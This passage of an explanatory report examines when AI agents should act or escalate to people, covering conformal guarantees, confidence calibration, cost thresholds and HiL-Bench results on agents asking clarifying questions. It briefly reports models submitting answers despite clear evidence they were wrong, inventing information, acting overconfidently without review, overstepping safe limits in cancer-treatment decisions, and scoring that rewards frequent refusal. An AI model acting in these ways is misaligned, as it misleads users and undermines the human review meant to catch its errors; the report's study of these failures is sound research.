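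The robot's error rate also depends partly on which calibration tasks the designer happens to collect. As *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains, the standard guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so any single set may produce a cut-off that allows too many errors. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual rules calibrated this way missed their target even though the average met it. KnowNo corrects for this by using a lower target error rate than the one it guarantees. With 400 calibration tasks, the target has to be about 11% to give 99% confidence that the error rate will stay below 15%.

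Such a margin doesn't help if the new tasks differ from the calibration tasks or if the model changes. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) compared ten methods for deciding when a medical language model should act, while the model kept adapting during the test. At error budgets of 20% and 25%, the model's average error rate was above the budget. Four methods correctly kept the model from acting, but five exceeded the budget in every repetition.

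The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. This is more plausible for someone using KnowNo than for a clerk checking refund claims, because people usually know which bowl they meant. But the robot asks so often that even occasional wrong answers matter. If people in the kitchen experiment had chosen wrongly one time in ten, the share of correct plans could have fallen from 87% to about 80%, below the target.

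### Making serious errors count for more

KnowNo counts putting a metal bowl in the microwave and putting a soda in the wrong drawer as equal errors. The designer can make the robot more cautious about serious errors only by lowering the tolerated error rate, which also makes it ask for help more often about sodas.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) generalised the method from error rates to losses. The designer assigns a loss to each kind of failure, and the method chooses a cut-off that keeps the average loss within a budget α. The loss must have a maximum, *B*, and must not increase as the robot keeps more options. The cut-off is acceptable if

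(total loss on the *n* calibration tasks + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose a failure counts as a loss of 1 in a soda task and 100 in a microwave task, and the limit on expected loss is 0.5 per task. With 400 calibration tasks, the total loss on them may be at most 0.5 × 401 − 100, or 100.5. The cut-off may therefore exclude the correct action in up to 100 soda tasks or in one microwave task. KnowNo, with a 15% error rate, would allow 59 failures in total, whichever tasks they occurred in.

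A designer could go further and include the stakes in the score. The robot would multiply its estimated chance of being wrong by the loss from that error, and ask if the result exceeded the cut-off. This is the cost rule, but with a calibrated cut-off instead of one based on the burden of asking. The robot would then ask about the microwave at a confidence level high enough for it to act on the drawer without asking. The average loss would stay within the budget even if the robot's confidence were inaccurate.

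The number of calibration tasks needed grows in proportion to the worst possible loss, as it did for the refund claims, because *B*/(*n* + 1) must not exceed α even with no failures in calibration. With a loss of 10,000 for a fire and the same budget, the designer would need about 20,000 calibration tasks.

Even a weighted average can hide a high error rate in a rare category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in structured commands, such as payments, where a wrong recipient does more harm than a wrong word in the message. Sensitive fields such as the recipient made up about 12% of all fields, so an overall error limit of 1% could allow errors in about 8% of them. Rahman and colleagues therefore gave each type of field its own limit and cut-off. But *n* examples cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/(*n* + 1), and they had at most 22 examples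 of login credentials in each calibration set. The lowest rate they could guarantee for credentials averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model, so they had to pool the rarest types.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) instead puts the cost of an error directly into the threshold, for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one. After answering, the small model should hand over if its chance of being right is below *q* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the larger model's accuracy, *c* is the cost of handing over, and *L* is the cost of an error. This is the cost rule with *q* in place of 1, and it also depends on a well-calibrated estimate of the small model's chance of being right.

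### Guarantees for language-model agents

Researchers have since applied these ideas from robotics to software agents. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains a system to coordinate several agents at the lowest cost that meets a reliability level the user chooses, and adjusts the conformal threshold as it does so.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for agents that operate a phone. One model estimates the risk of each proposed tap or text entry, and conformal risk control sets the risk level above which the agent may not proceed. A second model then decides whether to ask the user for confirmation, have the agent reconsider, or stop.

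Feng and colleagues say that a budget of 1% keeps harmful actions to at most 1% of those the agent carries out on its own. However, their formula divides by all proposed actions, including the ones the safeguard blocks. If the agent carries out only half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful. The budget also applies per action, so if each task involves 20 proposed actions, there could be an average of one harmful action in every five tasks.

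A guarantee for the whole task requires calibration on whole tasks. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) ran a small model through complete episodes with many combinations of two thresholds. One threshold determined when the model stopped reasoning, and the other determined when it handed a step to a larger model. They kept only combinations that passed statistical tests of both average performance and the share of steps handed over. The two thresholds affect each other because a model that reasons for too long can become more confident in a poor action and fail to hand over the step.

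If no combination passes, their agent does everything by itself. This keeps calls to the larger model within the limit but gives up the performance guarantee. A system that escalates to people for safety would instead need to default to asking every time.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Scale AI, a company that sells AI services, deal more directly with human review in *READY or Not*. They choose a confidence threshold on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on another. The system passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target. Reliability here is the share of cases the agent handles alone times its accuracy on them, plus the share people review times the reviewers' accuracy. The procedure can also be used to calculate how accurate the reviewers must be for the system to pass, and to set a separate limit on severe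 failures.

One test compared 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right by itself and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. Both review rates are high for a target that still allows almost one audit in four to be wrong.

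The agents finished each audit before the system decided whether to involve a person, so the researchers could test many thresholds on the same saved runs. If an agent asks a question halfway through, the answer changes what it does afterwards. Chatrath and colleagues point out that each rule for when to ask then needs its own runs or a simulation, so such a guarantee takes much more work to obtain.

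None of these papers reports a deployed product that uses such a guarantee to decide when to ask a person. The phone agent and the two-model system ran on benchmarks, and the audit study was retrospective. A company offering such a guarantee would also have to repeat the calibration whenever it updated the model or customers began using the product for different tasks.

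## Do language models weigh the cost of an error against their confidence?

KnowNo works only after someone has labelled hundreds of calibration tasks. A developer can avoid that work by letting a language model decide when to ask a person. The model will follow the cost rule only if its estimate of its own accuracy is roughly right and it weighs that estimate against the cost of an error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested both abilities in eight models, all small or since superseded. The models switched from asking to acting at very different levels of accuracy, and most overestimated their accuracy.

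### Finding a model's implicit threshold

The researchers used records of real human decisions and judgements, so they could check each prediction:

- whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking (119,390 bookings)
- whether a lender approved a loan (20,000 applications, half of them approved)
- whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic (159,686 comments)
- which of two films a viewer rated more highly

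The model received each case with a hint from a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a few features. For example, one hint might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. In a second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

All eight models escalated less often as the accuracy stated in the hint rose. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it switches from escalating to acting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated it by fitting a straight line to the model's escalation rates and finding where the line crosses 50%. For example, a model that escalates 80% of cases at a stated accuracy of 60%, and 20% of cases at 90%, has an implicit threshold of 75%.

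At this stage nobody had told the models what an error or a review would cost, so no threshold was wrong in itself. By the cost rule, a threshold τ is right when an error costs 1/(1 − τ) times as much as a review:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio at which it would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
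| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A model's size did not predict its threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. If the refund shop upgraded from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini, its agent would probably start paying many claims that it used to send to the clerk, without any change in the shop's policy.

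These thresholds are rough, because several models' escalation rates rose and fell as the stated accuracy increased instead of dropping at a single point. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of cases even if the hint stated 100% accuracy.

Factors other than accuracy also affected when the models escalated. In a side test, six of them predicted whom people would want a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable crash. Qwen3.5-9B escalated 68% of these dilemmas, although its predictions were right 61% of the time, above its usual threshold for acting without escalating. It may have treated the choice as one a person should make.

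### Most models overestimated their accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint, so the model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred this estimate from how often the model escalated. If a model escalates 30% of loan cases without a hint, and also escalates 30% when told that its accuracy is 85%, they put its own estimate at 85%. The method assumes that a model responds to its own estimate in the same way as to a number in the prompt.

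The researchers compared the self-estimates with actual accuracy for 304 combinations of a model and a group of similar cases. The models were overconfident in 201 of them (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80% for every model.

GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with a self-estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low on one group of loans and as much as 27 points too high on one group of comments, so a developer could not correct its estimates by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

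Overconfidence and a low threshold for acting are separate problems. Mixtral 8x7B greatly overestimated its accuracy but still escalated most cases because its threshold was high. GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy in most groups but acted readily.

### Reasoning helps a model use the costs it is given

The researchers next told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated a case with a predictive accuracy below 75%, the optimal threshold, or implemented its own answer in a case above it. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering.

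| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The low scores in the first row are not surprising, because the right threshold depends on costs that the models were not given. The second row is more informative, because Qwen3.5-9B barely reacted to the stated costs unless it could reason about them. GPT-5-mini used them even at its lowest reasoning setting, but that setting does not switch reasoning off completely.

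Even at the best score, about one decision in eight was wrong. The prompt gave both the accuracy and the cost ratio, so the model only had to calculate the 75% threshold and compare the accuracy with it.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, almost eliminated these errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model decided correctly about 100% of the time at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

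When the researchers removed the hint, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. At most of the tested cost ratios, this made little difference. With a ratio of 20, for example, the threshold is 95%, so the model escalates with any figure in that range. With a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the decision depends on the exact figure. At that ratio, only 48% to 68% of the model's decisions were correct.

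The model had therefore learned to apply the cost rule, but not to judge its own accuracy. Learning to apply the rule has limited value, because a line of ordinary code can compare an accuracy with a threshold without error. Estimating the accuracy to put into the rule is harder.

### A change in wording can look like caution

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether small open models follow a prompt that tells them to abstain if their probability of being correct is below a given level. Abstaining here means declining to answer rather than passing the case to a person, but the decision rule is similar.

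Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a confidence threshold of 75%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the option to abstain, but hardly to how confident they needed to be. They still barely responded to the threshold in a separate test where Moon also told them the probability that their answer was correct.

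If an agent escalates more often after a developer adds a sentence about costs, the developer therefore cannot conclude that the agent is weighing those costs. To find out, the developer would have to state at least two different costs and check whether the agent's decisions change with them.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four of the most capable models available abstained more as the confidence threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

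Researchers disagree about whether models misjudge their chances of success or fail to act on those judgments. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found no significant change in the models' confidence or their choice to answer. Applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards gave better results than letting them choose, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they did not act on. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found instead that models chose tasks roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but that those estimates were too optimistic.

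If Barkan and colleagues are right, better estimates would be enough to fix the models' decisions. If the models don't use their estimates when deciding, the developer also has to move the decision out of the model. Applying the threshold in separate code would work in either case, provided the estimate is reliable.

### Training a second model to predict errors

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, took both the estimate and the decision away from the language model. Most of them work at Zefr, a company that screens online content for advertisers. They had nine language models judge whether each of 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages broke a content rule, for example on hate or violence. People had already labelled all the texts and videos.

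Their system works in four steps:

1. The language model answers "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", and states its confidence.
2. The system records the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, along with the stated confidence and any "inconclusive" answer.
3. A simple statistical model, trained on earlier cases with known answers, uses these signals to estimate the probability that the language model is right.
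4. If the estimate is below a threshold, a human reviews the item.

The "inconclusive" answers also indicate what kind of help is needed. A senior reviewer can examine an item when the evidence is unclear, but someone has to rewrite an unclear rule.

On the texts, the predictor separated right answers from wrong ones better than the answer probabilities alone did. For GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC rose from 84% to 93%. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would give 50%.

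Bachar and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's costs were $38 with the predictor and $132 with the best threshold on answer probabilities. Trusting every answer would have cost $127. However, their formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. Only missed errors add a loss, but the formula also subtracts the cost of each error that a reviewer catches.

The table below is a recount from the published scores, with each error counted once. It sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a review at 0.64, the ratio Bachar and colleagues used. The test set had about 900 cases, and GPT-4o-mini got 150 of them wrong.

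| Method | Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Threshold on answer probabilities | 331 | about 117 | about 245 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | about 105 | about 140 |

The predictor caught nearly as many errors as the simpler method with fewer than half the reviews. But it cost only about 7% less than trusting every answer, not 70% less, and for most of the other models it would have cost more. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, reviewing lowers the total cost only if more than 64% of the escalated answers are wrong, and only about 58% of GPT-4.1-mini's 212 escalated answers were wrong.

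This is partly because the double counting makes reviews look more valuable than they are. By the cost rule, the threshold should be 1 − 0.64, or 36%, but minimising the flawed formula gave one near 50%. The predictor would also be more useful where errors are more serious. If an error cost four times as much as a review, the same 148 reviews would reduce GPT-4o-mini's total cost by about 45%.

The results on videos were mixed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the predictor cut the number of reviews from 90 to 20, but the published scores imply that it caught only about 8 of 45 errors, compared with about 30 for the simpler method.

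This kind of predictor also needs labelled examples for each task, about 3,500 for the texts and 800 for the videos. Bachar and colleagues assumed that costs were fixed and that reviewers never made mistakes, and they tested the system on old cases with no reviewers taking part.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared retraining a language model with training a separate selector to decide which of the model's answers to give. For Qwen3-14B, the selector made better choices about factual answers than a threshold on the model's calibrated confidence, while retraining brought no consistent gain. But on one of the question sets, even the selector did worse than never answering.

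### Stated confidence and IT tickets

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, shows what can happen when a system relies on a language model's reported confidence. The system had to send each request for technical help to one of eight departments. Gupta set the penalty at 0 for a correct choice, 1 for passing the decision to a human and 5 for a wrong choice. With these penalties, the system should route a request itself only if its choice is at least 80% likely to be right.

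Four language models sorted 1,000 tickets, once given only the department names and once also given 24 examples. The best set-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, got 47.7% right. GPT-4o-mini with examples stated 100% confidence on every ticket and got 45.9% right. If the system had relied on that stated confidence, it would have routed every ticket and made more than 500 errors.

Gupta then recalibrated the stated confidence by replacing each value with the accuracy observed at that value on other tickets. This almost removed the gap between confidence and accuracy. But every GPT-4o-mini ticket now had a confidence of 48%, so the scores still couldn't be used to tell which tickets were wrong.

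After recalibration, seven of the eight set-ups sent every ticket to a person. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, routed 19 tickets itself, all correctly. Recalibration therefore prevented routing mistakes but left almost all the work to people.

A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies did far better. At a threshold of 60%, it routed 70.5% of tickets by itself and got 95% of those right. The average cost per ticket was 0.47, compared with 0.76 if it had routed everything. The 60% threshold came close to the 80% chance of being right that the costs require, because the classifier was underconfident. It was right on about 85% of the tickets to which it gave a confidence between 60% and 70%, and on only about 73% of those between 50% and 60%.

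The comparison with the language models is uneven, because the classifier was trained on 33,486 labelled tickets, while the language models had no description of what the departments did. The language models were also small and older, and the costs were illustrative.

The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can be more informative than the confidence it states in words. Liu and Du (2026), in *LoMASA*, compared the two in a sales assistant that decides whether to commit to a price quote. They read the probabilities that Qwen3.6-35B gave to the answer options, much as KnowNo does with its lettered options. On average, these probabilities differed from actual accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and the model's stated confidence differed by 12.5.

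In simulated negotiations, the assistant settled 38% of decisions by itself. It passed 19.5% to the salesperson because the models' confidence was low, and fixed pricing rules sent the other 42.5% to a manager. The assistant's confidence was accurate on average, but it failed to pass on many of the cases that mattered most. Of the 49 decisions that risked selling too cheaply and that no fixed rule covered, it settled 15 without involving a person.

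### Newer models are still overconfident

Tests of 2026 models cover parts of this problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers to research questions but was right about 82% of the time. An agent this overconfident would pay a $200 refund, where the threshold is 97.5%, without asking, although the expected loss would be about seven times the cost of a review. The model also gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, so its stated confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

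Overconfidence persists in newer models. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna checked texts for invented claims, and their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 16 and 18 percentage points, respectively. Among several models made specifically for such judgements, overconfidence varied far more with the dataset than with the model. A company would therefore need to measure calibration on its own cases instead of relying on a published figure.

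Some newer models can partly predict which tasks they will succeed at. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical conjectures that it expected to settle, estimate its chance of success on each, and then attempt 87 of them. The estimates had an AUROC of 71%, which is clearly better than guessing (50%) but far from reliable.

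*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models become more careful when errors are more serious. Half of its 15,000 questions had an answer, and the other half required a refusal, for example because information was missing. Language models rated how harmful an error on each question would be, and people checked some of the ratings. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises harmful errors more heavily.

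| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Other questions correctly refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered more questions correctly than GPT-5 but scored slightly lower, because it more often answered questions it should have refused. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score of all 20 models, although it answered about as many questions correctly as GPT-5. The score favours models that refuse often, because half the questions should be refused. Gemini 3.6 Flash's high score therefore does not show that it adjusts its refusals to how serious an error would be.

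More reasoning did not reliably help. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna to its highest reasoning setting increased the share of answerable questions it answered correctly from 61.3% to 76.6%, but reduced the share of unanswerable questions it correctly refused from 78.5% to 62.5%. Bachar and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning inflated their models' confidence. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, reasoning helped when the prompt supplied the accuracy and the costs. Reasoning may help a model apply the cost rule to known numbers while making it more confident in answers it should doubt.

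Newer models still differ in how readily they act. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), nine models made decisions about cancer treatment. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro went beyond what was safe or committed too early in about 21% of cases, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven. None of these studies gave a late-2026 model both a stated cost ratio and the option of passing a case to a person, so the implicit thresholds of current models remain largely unmeasured.

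## Do coding agents notice when they need to ask?

In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, the model saw the whole case before it chose between acting and escalating. A coding agent often starts work without some fact that only its user knows, and may not come across the gap until it is halfway through. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents then ask or guess. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data and human expertise to AI developers. When they published the benchmark in April 2026, the leading models guessed too often and solved few of the tasks. By October, the best score had more than tripled.

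### Tasks with information removed

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real programming problems, and half from BIRD, in which the agent writes a database query to answer a question in ordinary language. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. There are three kinds:

- Missing information (42%). A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is.
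- Ambiguous requests (36%). A question concerns "countries in the Middle East", and people disagree about which countries belong there.
- Contradictory information (22%). A request asks for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The annotators could not use a gap if an experienced developer would fill it correctly out of habit, for example by trying a failed connection three times, or if the answer was in the code or the database. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without the missing answers and that at least one model could usually solve with them. A low score should therefore mean that an agent failed to ask, not that it cannot program.

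Most of the gaps surface only after the agent starts work. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the written database tasks and the option to ask questions, but no access to the databases. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore them. So an agent can't do well by asking all its questions at the start.

A program stands in for a well-informed colleague. When the agent asks a question, a second language model (Llama 3.3 70B) compares it with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of the gaps, the program returns the answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers two gaps gets an answer to only one.

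The simulated colleague recognised 91% of the relevant questions when Trinh and colleagues checked it against human judgements. At that rate, an agent that asked one good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers only about 69% of the time, unless it rephrased any rejected questions.

### Scoring over-asking and under-asking

Trinh and colleagues rate an agent's questions with a score called Ask-F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, so an agent that asks too much has low precision. Recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve, so an agent that asks too little has low recall. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

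Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the paper's example, a task has five gaps, and the agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of recall and precision would be 44%, which is generous for an agent that asked 46 questions that found no gap. If the agent had asked only the four useful questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 89%.

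Ask-F1 penalises over-asking and under-asking equally, even when one does more harm than the other. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks a single good question, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Another asks 16 questions and resolves all four gaps, for a precision of 25% and a recall of 100%. Both score 40%, but only the second has the information to finish the task. By the cost rule, the second agent is better if a wrong result is worse than 12 wasted questions.

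### First results: most gaps went unnoticed

Trinh and colleagues tested four models, giving each three attempts per task. They counted a task as solved if at least one attempt was correct, a measure called Pass@3.

| Model | Task type | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
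| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
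| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

With full information, the models solved 67% to 91% of the tasks. When they had to decide whether to ask, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39.3% of the database tasks and 9.4% of the software tasks. The paper's running text instead gives the best results as 38% and 12%.

The fall looks so steep partly because an agent must resolve every gap to solve a task. Claude found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to the 39.3% it achieved. The estimate is rough, since some gaps are easier to find than others, but it shows how an agent that notices most gaps can still fail most tasks. The same agent would do better in ordinary work, where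 a user can live with one wrong detail or correct it later.

The three-attempt scores also overstate how well the agents would do for a user who gives them a job once. A task counts as solved if Claude succeeded in any of its three attempts, so its single-attempt success rate on the database tasks could be as low as 13%.

### How the models' errors differed

The two GPT models asked too few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task, although the tasks had four gaps on average. More than half of its questions were relevant, so it mainly needed to ask more. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find "mentorship" badges but searched for any badge. In another, it based its answer on a database column that the documentation described as nonexistent. Making such a model more cautious would not be enough, because it still won't ask about a gap it has not noticed.

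Gemini 3.1 Pro asked too many questions on the database tasks, averaging 6.6 per task. Nearly two thirds of them didn't identify a gap, often because they were too broad. On the software tasks, it asked far fewer questions and found only about a third of the gaps.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at asking questions on database tasks but not on software tasks, where only a quarter of its questions were relevant. Trinh and colleagues also report that it often noticed a problem and did nothing about it. They looked at "alignment failures", in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information. In runs where Claude couldn't ask anyone, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong in nine of only 20 such failures (45%). In runs where it could ask, it did the same in eight of 20. A language model classified the failures, and people checked samples of its work.

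None of the four models found more than 37% of the gaps in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common programming solutions that they fill a gap with the usual one. An undefined business term is easier to recognise as missing information. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, including where the annotators could hide the gaps.

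### Training a model to ask better questions

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and receives rewards for good behaviour. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks of each type.

The model gained 0.3 points for a question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the task, it also gained from 0 to 1 point, equal to the share of the gaps it had found.

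In a task with four gaps, these rewards favor asking whenever the chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%, because a new gap earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a wasted question loses 0.1. A company whose staff take hours to answer might want a higher threshold, which would require changing the rewards and retraining the model.

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench*, a post on Scale's blog, that training a model raised its Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also solved more tasks. Training on one type of task improved its questions on the other, though by less. They conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognise when it cannot resolve an uncertainty by itself.

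The transfer between task types supports that conclusion, but both types use the same rules for planting gaps and the same simulated colleague. The model may partly have learned what HiL-Bench's gaps look like and how specific a question must be for the simulated colleague to accept it. A test with real users would help separate the two explanations. Scale also has a commercial interest in the finding that models lack a skill that training can supply.

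### Scores after six months

Part of the problem was the instructions that agents receive. In May 2026, Scale Labs, which publishes the company's benchmarks, tested coding products that already had a function for asking the user. One set of tuned instructions raised the Pass@3 of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%. The same tuning raised Claude Code's, from Anthropic, only from 3% to 15%, so a company cannot assume that instructions that work in one product will work in another.

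Newer models then did much better. The table shows results for both types of task combined:

| Model | Tasks solved | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.3% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.7% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | not listed |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | not listed |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% | not listed |

The last three scores come from the Scale Labs front page on 22 October 2026. Meta had released Muse Wonder ten days earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model*. The front page does not name the measure, but it is probably Pass@3. In June, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* used combined Pass@3, with 24.33 for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Wonder's exact October score, 79.67%, also corresponds to a whole number of tasks (239 of 300), as a Pass@3 score would.

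If the measure is the same, the best result rose from 24% to 80% in about six months. Most of that improvement must come from resolving more gaps, because better programming can explain only a small part of it. Claude Opus 4.6 already solved about 80% of the tasks when it had full information. A perfect programmer that noticed gaps no better than Claude did would have solved only about 30% when it had to ask. Developers have also begun to promote this ability. Mint's *Meta launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full AI models* lists asking users for clarification when necessary among the model's advertised features.

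An agent can score 80% and still miss many gaps. By the same rough arithmetic as before, an agent that finds 80% of the gaps would resolve all four in about 41% of single attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 80% of the time. The October scores also don't include precision or Ask-F1, so Muse Wonder could have reached its result by asking a few well-aimed questions or a great many. The number of questions matters as much to the user who has to answer them as the number of solved tasks.

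There are two more reasons to treat the scores with caution. Scale has published 200 of the 300 tasks, so developers could have trained their models on them, and the front page has no separate score for the 100 private ones. Scale also has close ties to Meta, whose models hold the top two places. Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang now runs Meta's AI unit. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but the evidence would be stronger if an independent group repeated the tests.

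### Every gap is serious and every answer is right

In HiL-Bench, a wrong guess about any gap ruins the task, and a correct guess is very unlikely, so the agent should always ask once it has checked that it can't find the answer itself. Real instructions also leave out many details that hardly matter, and an agent that asked about all of them would be a nuisance. *LHAW*, also from Scale AI, removes information at adjustable levels of severity, so it can include milder gaps.

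The scoring also gives a wrong definition of a quick pit stop the same weight as an error that would delete a customer's data. A high score therefore shows that an agent recognises missing information, but not that it asks more readily when a mistake would do more harm. The refund agent has to realise that a manager may have promised something by phone, and it has to ask about this more readily for the chairs than for the mug.

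The simulated colleague is also always available, answers immediately and knows the correct answer. A real one may be in a meeting, misremember what the team agreed or approve whatever the agent suggests. Real people can also answer several questions at once, which HiL-Bench does not allow. This discourages an agent from collecting its questions into one message, even though a busy user might prefer a single message.

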